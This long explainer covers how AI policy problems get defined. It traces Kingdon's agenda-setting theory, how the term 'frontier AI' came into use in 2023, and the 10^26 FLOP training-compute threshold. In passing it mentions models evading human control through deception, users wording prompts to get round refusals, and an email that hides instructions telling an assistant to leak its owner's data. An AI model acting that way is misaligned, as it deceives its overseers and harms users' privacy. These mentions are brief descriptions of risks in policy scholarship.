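# Problem definition in AI policy: "frontier AI", compute thresholds and systemic risk

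## How policy scholars explain which problems governments take up

Problem definition is the part of policymaking that settles what is wrong, as distinct from what to do about it. In AI policy, that means deciding which systems are dangerous, what harm they could do, what would cause it and what kind of remedy fits. Governments seldom do this alone. From 2021 on, AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, supplied much of the vocabulary that lawmakers and diplomats now use, such as "frontier AI", thresholds of computing power and models with "systemic risk". Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied how such ideas get into government, mostly in health, transport and energy policy.

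Their work helps explain why US laws repeat a number from a revoked executive order. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California put the same number into a state law that September, and other US laws of 2025 and 2026 repeat it. The revoked order had no legal force, so nothing required these legislators to keep its figure. They seem to have treated it as part of the description of the problem, and that description evidently did not depend on the policy in which it first appeared.

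A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on a very broad body of data, such as text from across the internet, and can then adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The figure is a total for the whole training process, not a rate per second.

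### Conditions and problems

Most scholars of agenda-setting start from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon spent four years in the late 1970s interviewing officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about which subjects occupied them and why. The book distinguishes between conditions and problems. People put up with conditions such as bad weather, incurable illness and poverty every day. A condition becomes a problem once people believe they should do something about it.

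More facts do not necessarily produce that belief or determine what people believe should be done. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) borrows an example from the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis: research can establish how AIDS spreads, but it cannot settle whether AIDS is a matter of health, education, politics or morals. Zahariadis and others use the term "ambiguity" when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) treats this as the situation that Kingdon's theory exists to explain. How officials classify a problem affects what they have to do about it. If they class disabled people's difficulty in getting around a city as a transport problem, a fleet of special vans is enough, but if they class it as a civil-rights problem, the city has to refit its buses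 and subways at great cost.

Kingdon described three ways that conditions come to officials' notice. Indicators are figures that agencies and researchers routinely collect. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter in a college textbook, gives the example of doctors in the early 2000s who reported a growing number of deaths from opioid addiction. Many indicators change without affecting policy, and the ones that matter usually have an interest group or an agency drawing attention to them. Focusing events are sudden occurrences, such as a crash or a mass shooting, that draw official attention to a problem. Feedback is what officials learn from existing programmes through audits, complaints and budget overruns.

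Popular accounts give the most credit to focusing events, such as disasters, and probably too much. Thomas Birkland's research, which Signé reviews in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), found that whether a disaster opens the way to new policy depends on how clear its causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are already prepared to use it.

### Streams, windows and entrepreneurs

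Kingdon thought policymaking rarely follows the usual account, in which someone notices a problem, experts devise solutions and politicians pick one. His alternative, now called the multiple-streams model, grew out of a 1972 theory by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who described organisations as "garbage cans" into which people throw problems and solutions with little regard for whether they match. Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government and distinguished three streams of activity.

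In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve action. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices work on proposals, often for years and with no particular problem in mind. They drop most of these proposals, and those that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with the values of the people who would vote on them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, interest-group pressure and what politicians take to be the national mood. Each stream moves at its own pace, so a proposal can be ready a decade before anyone in power wants it.

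Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A window may open on schedule, as with a new presidency or the renewal of an expiring law, or without warning after a disaster. It does not stay open long, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can shift within days, but a workable proposal takes years of drafting and criticism, so people who begin drafting after the window opens usually finish too late. Those who already have a proposal ready have an advantage that depends little on whether they have the best account of the problem.

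Kingdon called a person who brings problems, proposals and politics together a policy entrepreneur. Mintrom (2019) quotes Kingdon as identifying such people by their willingness to invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a later return. The entrepreneur may be a senator, a lobbyist, an academic or a civil servant. Much of the work comes before a policy window opens, in what Kingdon called "softening up". Hudson's *Policy Windows* collects passages on this stage, when entrepreneurs use papers, speeches, hearings and private meetings to accustom officials and the specialist community to an idea.

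### A worked example: the health maintenance organisation

In one of Kingdon's own cases, expensive medicine went from being a condition to being a problem. In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for the old and the poor. By the end of the decade both cost far more than forecasters had expected, which gave officials an indicator as well as unwelcome feedback. In July 1969 President Richard Nixon spoke of a "massive crisis" in health care.

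One possible remedy was the prepaid plan that Kaiser Permanente had run in California since the 1940s. Members paid a fixed sum, and the plan's doctors treated them as needed. Reformers admired this arrangement and organised medicine had fought it, but for years the federal government did little to support or oppose it. Meanwhile, the politics had shifted, as Democrats were gathering behind national health insurance and Nixon's officials wanted an initiative of their own that would not enlarge the state.

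In February 1970 Paul Ellwood, a Minneapolis physician, told officials of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare that costs were rising because insurers paid doctors a fee for each service, so doctors earned more when patients were ill. A fixed payment, he argued, would reward them for keeping people well. He renamed the old prepaid plan the "health maintenance organization", which sounded like a business and appealed to a Republican administration. Nixon recommended such organisations to Congress in 1971 and signed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in December 1973, after Congress had rewritten much of the proposal. The act provided grants and loans and obliged many employers to offer a prepaid plan where one existed, but it also required the plans to provide benefits that made them expensive to run.

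The worry about costs and the prepaid plan both existed before Ellwood. He added a causal argument connecting them, and a name, at a time when officials were looking for something to propose.

The rewriting in Congress shows a gap in the original theory, which focused on how subjects reach the agenda more than on what happens to them afterwards. Later scholars have tried to fill this gap. Signé describes a version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that distinguishes two windows. In the agenda window, entrepreneurs attach a proposal to a problem. In the decision window, politicians gather votes for it, and vetoes, party discipline and the size of majorities can affect the outcome. A definition can therefore reach the agenda without being adopted. This distinction is important in AI policy, where governors have vetoed bills and presidents have cancelled their predecessors' orders.

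Critics also complain that the theory is too flexible, more a descriptive tool than a source of testable claims. They have a point, since a determined analyst can find three streams behind almost any law once it has passed. The theory is useful when it leads analysts to check facts that could have turned out otherwise: whether a proposal existed before the issue drew attention, who carried it to officials, and what rival proposals were available. Even these facts seldom show where an idea began, and Kingdon doubted that anyone could trace ideas to their origin.

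### What a definition contains

Kingdon's entrepreneurs work mostly on solutions. Knaggård (2013), in *Framing the Problem*, argued that Kingdon's theory therefore neglected the people who turn a condition into a problem, and proposed a separate role for them, later named the problem broker. A broker tries to persuade officials that something is wrong, without necessarily proposing a remedy. The broker's description of the problem still constrains everyone who works on it later, because it makes some policies seem natural and leads people to overlook others.

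Deborah Stone studied how descriptions of a problem assign blame. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), Stone argued that people fight over causes because causes determine who must pay or change. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists the four types of cause in Stone's scheme. An accidental cause is fate or nature, as with an earthquake, and leaves no one to blame. An intentional cause is a person or firm that knowingly did harm, such as a company that chose profit over pollution control. An inadvertent cause is a deliberate act whose result the person did not foresee or want, through ignorance or carelessness. A mechanical cause is a person's will carried out by a machine, or by subordinates who follow orders without using their own judgement. People who want government to act try to show that a problem is not an accident,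 and those who fear regulation try to show that it is. Much of the argument over AI has this form. If a model helps someone make a weapon, people may blame a malicious user or a careless developer, and the two explanations lead to different laws.

In a 1993 article in the *Journal of Communication*, the communication scholar Robert Entman gave the most widely used list of what framing does. He wrote that framing something means selecting some aspects of reality and making them prominent to promote a definition of the problem, an interpretation of its cause, a moral evaluation and a recommended treatment. A single text need not contain all four.

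For following definitions through laws, a slightly different list works better. It has four parts:

- the object, meaning the things or activities to be governed;
- the harm that people fear from them;
- the cause of that harm;
- the kind of remedy that fits.

Cause and remedy come directly from Entman. Moral evaluation is part of the harm, since calling an outcome a harm already judges it. The object is listed separately because a legislator has to specify which models a duty covers, while a speaker can warn about "powerful AI" in general.

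The four parts of a problem definition can change independently. In Ellwood's case, the object was the way Americans paid for medical care, the harm was runaway cost, the cause was paying a fee for each service, and the remedy was the prepaid plan with federal help. The duty on employers to offer such plans lapsed in 1995, but by then the plans were common. With AI, a new government might keep the boundary its predecessor drew around large models but fear a different harm from them, or keep the fear and drop the remedy. Asking whether a definition "survived" a change of government therefore means asking about each part separately, and the answers may differ. After the order was revoked, a figure for marking off the object plainly persisted, but that alone is no evidence that the other parts did.

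### Who supplies definitions

When governments do not understand a technical subject, they look for people who do. In 1992, in the journal *International Organization*, the international relations scholar Peter Haas described one such group, the epistemic community, as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, tests for whether a claim is valid, and a policy aim. Many expert groups have a common policy aim, but fewer agree on causes, and fewer still on what evidence would prove them wrong. Whether AI safety researchers meet all of Haas's conditions is open to dispute, particularly the condition of shared tests of validity, because many of the harms they worry about have not happened.

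In 2014, Jan-Peter Voß and Arno Simons used the term "instrument constituency" for a network of people and organizations whose common interest is a particular policy tool. They found such a network of economists, consultants, think tanks and firms behind emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Some members believed the tool was effective, some had built careers or businesses on it, and many had done both. Members of an instrument constituency may look for new problems to which they can apply their tool, a habit Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett have described as solutions chasing problems.

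The same people may belong to both groups, and the best way to tell which role they are playing is to watch what they do when circumstances change and a policy tool stops tracking the cause of the problem. Experts who care first about the causal claim should be willing to give up the tool, while members of an instrument constituency will tend to keep it and find another justification. Compute thresholds are an obvious candidate for this test.

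Signé cites a 2025 study by Khanal and colleagues, who call the largest technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs". These firms can promote some problems over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. They therefore work in all three streams at once and have less need to wait for a policy window. The leading AI developers also employ many of the field's safety researchers, which makes it hard to tell on whose behalf someone has proposed a given definition.

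Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that established definitions often last because a small group of participants can hold a policy monopoly, by controlling both the accepted understanding of an issue (its "policy image") and access to the institutions that decide on it. Change then comes in bursts, when outsiders spread a new image or find another institution willing to hear them. One of their main cases was American nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single congressional committee ran civilian nuclear policy with little outside interference, and nuclear power was seen as a source of cheap energy and progress. Critics who could not persuade those bodies took their doubts about safety to licensing hearings, courts and state governments, and the public gradually came to associate nuclear power more with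 danger than with progress. Orders for new reactors had already nearly stopped by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Baumgartner and Jones called the search for a friendlier institution "venue shopping". It is one possible explanation for why the 10^26 figure moved from federal to state policy. People the White House no longer listened to could take the same definition to a state capital, where different officials had the power to decide.

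### American AI policy before the new vocabulary

Researchers concerned with AI risk came late to this literature. Perry and Uuk complained in 2019 that their colleagues had written a lot about which policies states should adopt but hardly anything about how states come to adopt them. They proposed a new subfield, "AI policymaking strategy", to study that process and learn from it how to design proposals and advocate for them. The field was tiny then, with annual spending on AI risk between $9 million and $20 million according to the estimates they cite.

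They asked what each of Kingdon's streams meant for people like themselves. They expected AI risk to attract few "publics", meaning groups with a standing interest in the subject, because the danger seemed remote and abstract. They noted that fights over regulation usually stay among regulators, experts and business, which suggests that a small group of specialists could have a lot of influence. They advised working on nearer-term problems to gain access to officials. They recalled that campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press when they talked about "armed quadcopters" and a great deal when a short film called the same machines "slaughterbots". They also asked whether the next administration would reverse a policy, and whether an advocacy group could keep its influence through a change of government. Their essay sets out a research programme, with more questions than findings,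 and is not evidence that anybody followed it.

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) is the best source on what the US government thought the AI problem was between January 2016 and December 2020. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist, collected the 66 documents from that period that the federal government itself listed as key to its AI strategy. He removed a duplicate and two that barely discussed AI, which left 63 documents, or about 2,300 pages of strategies, technical reports, budget papers and requests for information. He read them paragraph by paragraph and tagged more than 4,100 relevant paragraphs for focusing events, indicators, problems, solutions and broader framings. The study's percentages give each document equal weight so that long documents don't dominate the results.

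Schiff grouped most of the tags under two outlooks: "traditional", which covered growth, competition, security and technical progress, and "transformative", which covered social and ethical harms and giving the public a say. A "hybrid" label covered matters such as privacy, safety and trust, which sound ethical but which officials often defended by arguing that people would otherwise be slow to adopt AI.

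The traditional outlook dominated. Nearly 96% of the focusing events in the documents were traditional, and so were 84% of the indicators. Only ten documents mentioned any transformative focusing event, although the period included well-publicised scandals over biased facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars. Of the 63 documents, 57 raised ethics and 59 raised innovation, but innovation was the leading theme in 40 and ethics in 12. The most common problem was the need to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups and value alignment together made up about 16% of the problems that Schiff counted.

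The documents rarely mentioned the concerns of AI safety researchers. Schiff excluded problems mentioned fewer than 63 times, an average of once per document, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, fell below that threshold. Warnings from famous figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which newspapers had covered heavily, hardly appeared either. Value alignment met the threshold, so officials had at least encountered the idea that a system's aims might diverge from human ones, though the term can cover much besides catastrophic risk.

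Schiff coded the documents alone, so the study can't show whether a second reader would have agreed, though the pattern is lopsided enough that a different coder would be unlikely to reverse it. The documents also come almost entirely from the executive branch. They leave out congressional hearings, lobbying and private meetings, where most softening up would take place, so an idea could have been circulating among staff in 2020 without appearing in an official strategy.

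Schiff offered explanations for why ethical concern so rarely became policy, two of them from Kingdon's account of which proposals survive. Some proposals, such as redistribution or strict precautionary regulation, went beyond what American policymakers would accept. Others were not feasible because nobody had a method that an agency could apply. A 2019 plan from the Department of Commerce and its standards institute stated that people agreed AI standards should reflect ethical considerations, but that it was unclear how, or whether the science was good enough yet. Individual agencies also interpreted broad ethical instructions in terms of their existing work, so road-safety regulators addressed crashes but not inequality. Schiff concluded that the policy window was still open, and that policy entrepreneurs who could turn their concerns into concrete, workable proposals might find a willing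 audience.

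## How "frontier AI" became the name of the problem

The federal strategies that Schiff read, the last of them from 2020, rarely mention the kind of AI system that worried safety researchers most. By September 2023, a British government taskforce and an association of leading AI developers had both named themselves after these systems, using the word "frontier". The taskforce took its name nine weeks after a white paper used the word.

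### An ordinary adjective

"Frontier" has long been used to describe cutting-edge research. *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 post on the blog Making Science Public about the origins of the phrase, cites a 1955 example about guided missiles from the Oxford English Dictionary. The blogger searched newspapers and academic journals and found the exact phrase "frontier AI" from about 2018 on, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, had promised to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest journal article in the search results, from 2019, had Chinese authors and was about AI in medicine. Translation may partly explain the Chinese examples, since official Chinese has a stock adjective for cutting-edge work, *qianyan*, that is often translated as "frontier". In these early examples the word meant advanced and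 did not suggest that the AI was dangerous.

### The definition of July 2023

On 6 July 2023 a group of 24 academics, think-tank researchers, lawyers and company staff gave the phrase its second meaning in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper applied it to very capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to ...". Its examples of such capabilities were enabling a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, producing personalised disinformation with little instruction, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

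The word "could" lets the definition cover models not yet known to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues thought that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe, so in July 2023 the category may have had no members. They advised regulators to assume that the next generation would qualify, because nobody could reliably predict when the dangerous capabilities would arrive and most of the precautions they wanted had to be in place before then. They also left out narrow systems, however dangerous. Other researchers had used a drug-discovery program to generate more than 40,000 candidate toxic molecules, but someone who builds a tool for that purpose knows what it is for, and Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws could deal with that person.

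"Frontier AI Regulation" based its case for special regulation on three difficulties, starting with what it called the unexpected capabilities problem. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared abruptly. People also find new abilities after release. Users discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things it can't do alone. A developer may therefore sell a model without knowing everything it can do.

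Researchers still disagree about how real the sudden jumps in models' abilities are. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that some of the abruptness comes from how researchers score the tests, but also reports small-scale experiments in which a network does seem to reorganise itself suddenly. The policy argument can hold either way, because it requires only that developers can't forecast which skills a new model will have, and that can be true even if progress is smooth on average.

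The second difficulty was safe deployment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send out its owner's data. Harm also often depends on context that the developer never sees, since the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

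The third was proliferation. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Even if a developer keeps its model private, competitors commonly match it within a year or two, and someone may steal it sooner.

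Because of these difficulties, a developer could release a dangerous capability without knowing it, and then be unable to fully block its use or take it back. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as in policing or power stations, apply too late to prevent this. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted government to regulate developers from before training until well after release. They proposed safety standards written with outside experts, beginning with tests for dangerous capabilities and independent scrutiny of the results. They also proposed disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection so that regulators could see what companies were doing. Their options for ensuring compliance ranged from voluntary certification through fines to a licence for releasing a frontier model, and perhaps for developing one. They compared the development licence to American rules for experimental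 aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights. They thought licensing could be excessive for the systems of 2023, and warned that rushed regulation might lock in bad rules or entrench the largest firms.

The term "frontier AI" supplies all four parts of a problem definition. The object is the highly capable foundation model, and the harm is large-scale damage to public safety. The cause is what Deborah Stone would call inadvertent, because a developer deliberately builds a capable model but doesn't foresee what else it can do. The remedy, oversight of developers before release, follows almost automatically. The name also gave its users an advantage in debate. Anyone who accepts "frontier AI" in this sense as the subject of a hearing has accepted that such models may be dangerous. A sceptic then has to argue that no model fits the category, which is hard to prove about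 models that don't exist yet.

### Nine weeks in the summer of 2023

OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, both posted the white paper on their websites, CNAS under the title *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). On 10 July three of its authors, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, all from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, summarised it in a blog post, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*. The post reworded the definition slightly and added that the rules would be politically attractive because they would probably reach only a handful of rich companies and leave other developers more or less alone. That same summer CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ran workshops with CNAS on how regulation might define "frontier AI", with Microsoft and OpenAI staff as technical contributors.

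On 26 July, Anthropic (2023), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took up the word "frontier" in a joint statement founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that would identify safety practices, support safety research and share information with governments. Confino (2023), a reporter for *Fortune*, described it as a trade organisation and possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum defines frontier models only by whether they can do more than existing ones, and doesn't mention danger. Taken literally, this is a strange membership rule. The Forum admits companies that "develop and deploy" frontier models, but a deployed model already exists, so it can't surpass the most advanced existing models.

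In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April, with £100 million. On 7 September its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. His first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), gives "potentially significant frontier risks" as the reason for the change. Twelve days later, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating such risk. The government's definition of frontier AI, quoted in UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), matches the GovAI blog post word for word.

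That autumn, before hosting an international meeting at Bletchley Park, the UK government adopted a different definition. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI by comparing models with each other, as the Forum had done.

| 2023 | Source | Models | What puts them at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues, white paper | "highly capable foundation models" | "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" |
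| 10 July | Anderljung and colleagues, blog post | "highly capable foundation models" | "could have dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety" |
| 26 July | Anthropic and partners, Frontier Model Forum | "large-scale machine-learning models" | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" |
| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce, in UKTN | "highly capable foundation models" | "could have dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety" |
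| Autumn | UK government, summit introduction | "highly capable general-purpose AI models" | "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" |

The identical wording is strong evidence that officials took their definition from GovAI, but it doesn't show that they took their priorities from there. In June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* had already given the taskforce the job of researching AI safety and informing international "guardrails". The white paper, published weeks later, gave the government a name and a definition for work that ministers had already decided to do.

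### Why this word and not another

Safety researchers had many older terms. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review from the Institute for Law and AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 of them. One of the best known is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to the review, the term is familiar and lets the public judge what companies are openly trying to build. But people use it inconsistently, there is no agreed test for it, and it sounds speculative, which can delay action even if the technology is close.

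A different weakness of the term "transformative AI" is that an inspector can't examine a model and find out whether it will qualify. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on an online forum for effective altruists, defines the term in two ways, as AI that brings about a change comparable to the industrial revolution or as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast.

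"Foundation model" had a settled meaning and a place in European debates, but it covers modest systems as well as the most powerful ones. The closest rival was "highly capable foundation model", which Microsoft had used that May. The Institute for Law and AI's review favours terms of this kind because they describe existing systems and set no upper limit on the capabilities of later ones. At least one alternative was therefore clearer than "frontier".

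The term's advantages were political. The forum post advised people trying to improve government policy on AI risk, and it judged words by their effect on an audience. It noted that "frontier" suggested discovery and had gone down well in Washington, from John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" to a proposed Endless Frontier Act. Because the companies had adopted the word, using it might also make a speaker seem friendlier to industry. One person consulted for the post disliked the echo of colonial expansion. Choosing a word for its appeal is a form of what Kingdon called softening up, and Paul Ellwood had done much the same when he found a businesslike name for the prepaid health plan. The post came after the Forum's launch, so it isn't evidence of why Anderljung's group picked the word, but it helps explain why others kept it.

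The word also suited governments that wanted to promote AI while warning about its risks. Making Science Public compares it to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest innovation or existential risk. In a single sentence to Parliament, British ministers promised economic growth from frontier models and warned of their risks. Officials who cared most about innovation, like those in Schiff's study, could adopt the term without seeming to oppose the technology, which would have been harder with "dangerous AI".

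### Who wrote the definition

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, complained on social media that the government had let the AI industry set the summit's agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. The first proper definition he could find was in the July white paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors "but predominantly others".

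Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the headcount. Nine of the 24 authors had a tie to an AI developer. Four listed OpenAI among their affiliations, and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Two were at Google DeepMind, one was at Microsoft and one was at Cohere's research arm. The other 15 came from universities, think tanks, non-profits and a law firm.

But the authors didn't contribute equally. The paper credits Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, with the fullest contribution, which covers writing, research and setting the direction. GovAI's *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?*, a page about a webinar on the paper, names Anderljung and O'Keefe as the paper's lead authors. Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, which was in print five years earlier, but OpenAI staff had a much larger part in making it mean something dangerous than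 a list of 24 names suggests.

The wording of the two British definitions gives mixed support to his broader charge that industry set the agenda. The taskforce's definition came from a post by three GovAI researchers, none of them company employees. The later summit definition is much closer to the Forum's, and the government acknowledged building on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors".

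None of this settles whose interests the OpenAI authors were serving. In their blog post, Anderljung and colleagues called suspicion of company co-authors "healthy" and invited readers to act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should have deep access to the confidential records of companies like OpenAI. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, co-wrote the 2023 paper while at OpenAI and had left by January 2026. This counts a little in the OpenAI authors' favour, because he, at least, still supported outside scrutiny after leaving the company.

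### Newest or most dangerous

The two meanings of "frontier" led almost at once to disagreement over whether ChatGPT qualified. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the summit, counted the models behind ChatGPT as frontier AI. In the same month, Caetano and Simpson-Young (2023) combined the two tests in *Policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit*, written for the Gradient Institute in Australia, and concluded that ChatGPT did not qualify. They considered the public version of GPT-4 neither capable nor dangerous enough, but thought an earlier version that OpenAI kept in-house did qualify because it would explain how to build a bomb.

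Anderljung and colleagues treated a model's newness as a sign of possible danger. Regulators could look for dangerous models among those that advanced the state of the art, since unknown capabilities would appear there first. Their definition didn't depend on a model's rank, so an older model that could help make a weapon would still be frontier AI. They expected that once people had identified dangerous systems, regulators could also pick out training projects likely to produce the same capabilities, even if those projects didn't advance the state of the art.

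Under the relative definition, a dangerous model would fall outside the law once newer models overtook it. Suppose a model released this year is the first to give real help with a biological weapon, and competitors match it within two years, the pace the white paper reported. By then several companies have the capability, some may have published their models for anyone to download, and the best systems have moved on, so none of the models that can help with the weapon is still at the frontier. A law that used the relative test would have covered the capability while one company held it and stopped covering it once many people did, although proliferation was one of the three original reasons for regulating. The Institute for Law and AI's review warns of this gap. It also gives an older example of a legal term that failed to cover what it was meant to. The Outer Space Treaty banned putting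 nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a weapon that could travel through space without strictly entering orbit.

Defining the class by danger closes the gap but creates other problems. Someone has to identify the dangerous capabilities, including any that nobody has thought of yet, and devise tests that detect them, preferably before release. As the technology spreads, the class would also come to include ordinary, older models that few people would call frontier.

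Later writers have mostly accepted the ambiguity. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines frontier models as cutting-edge or highly capable and adds that they "may" have hazardous capabilities, so a model need not be dangerous to qualify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the class by capability and lets its boundary move, both as the technology advances and as developers give models new tools and permissions. Brundage and colleagues, at least four of whom also worked on the 2023 paper, count general-purpose systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" as frontier AI. A model therefore stays in scope for about a year after a better one appears, whatever it can do.

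Legislators need a precise definition, and developers would like to know before training begins whether the law will apply. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition of "frontier AI" was too imprecise for regulation. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first way to identify the models it was meant to cover.

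## Training-compute thresholds as the boundary of the problem

Training compute appeals to people who draft rules because anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate it on paper. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments the model reads during training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about twice as much again, or four more operations. Total training compute is therefore roughly

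6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training the 405-billion-parameter model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta published. That is almost four times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, but the usual American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 2.6 times as high as the model's total. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

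Training compute can also be estimated from hardware use. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and large training jobs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so the total was roughly 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 15%, which would matter only for a model very close to a threshold. An outsider who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can therefore check the compute it declares without seeing the model.

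A much smaller model can fall under both thresholds and still perform well. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a stronger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek retrained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its reasoning model R1. One of these models was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion parameters and was originally trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The retraining added almost nothing to that total. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take less than a thousandth of the original compute. DeepSeek reported that the retrained model beat o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

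### Where 10^26 came from

In an appendix to their July 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues gave an example of a simple rule for defining "frontier AI". They suggested that regulators could treat any foundation model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP as one that might have dangerous capabilities. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about a fifth of that threshold.

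President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 less than four months later, on 30 October. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, sets the order's two definitions side by side. The first describes a "dual-use foundation model" in words, as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The examples, which closely resemble the dangers in the white paper, are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control by deception.

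The second definition is a placeholder. The order told the Department of Commerce to set and regularly update technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the reporting duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order also covered computing clusters that could reach 10^20 operations per second. At that peak rate, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10^26. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that kept the 10^26 figure, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule became final.

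The lower biological threshold makes sense because models of proteins and DNA are small compared with chatbots, and the order's drafters feared that some of these biological models could help design a pathogen. When the order was issued, at least one existing model already exceeded this threshold, while no known model had crossed the general one. In mid-2023, the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University had described a protein model with 100 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the biological threshold.

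The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, was involved in some of the drafting. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. In a September 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", a few days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped draft it. According to the letter, a RAND spokesperson later described this work as initial recommendations for some provisions, while *Politico* reported a larger role. Cruz believed RAND had an "outsized" influence on the section that contains the reporting duty. The letter is hostile to RAND and gives its reply only in Cruz's words, but both sides agree that RAND contributed.

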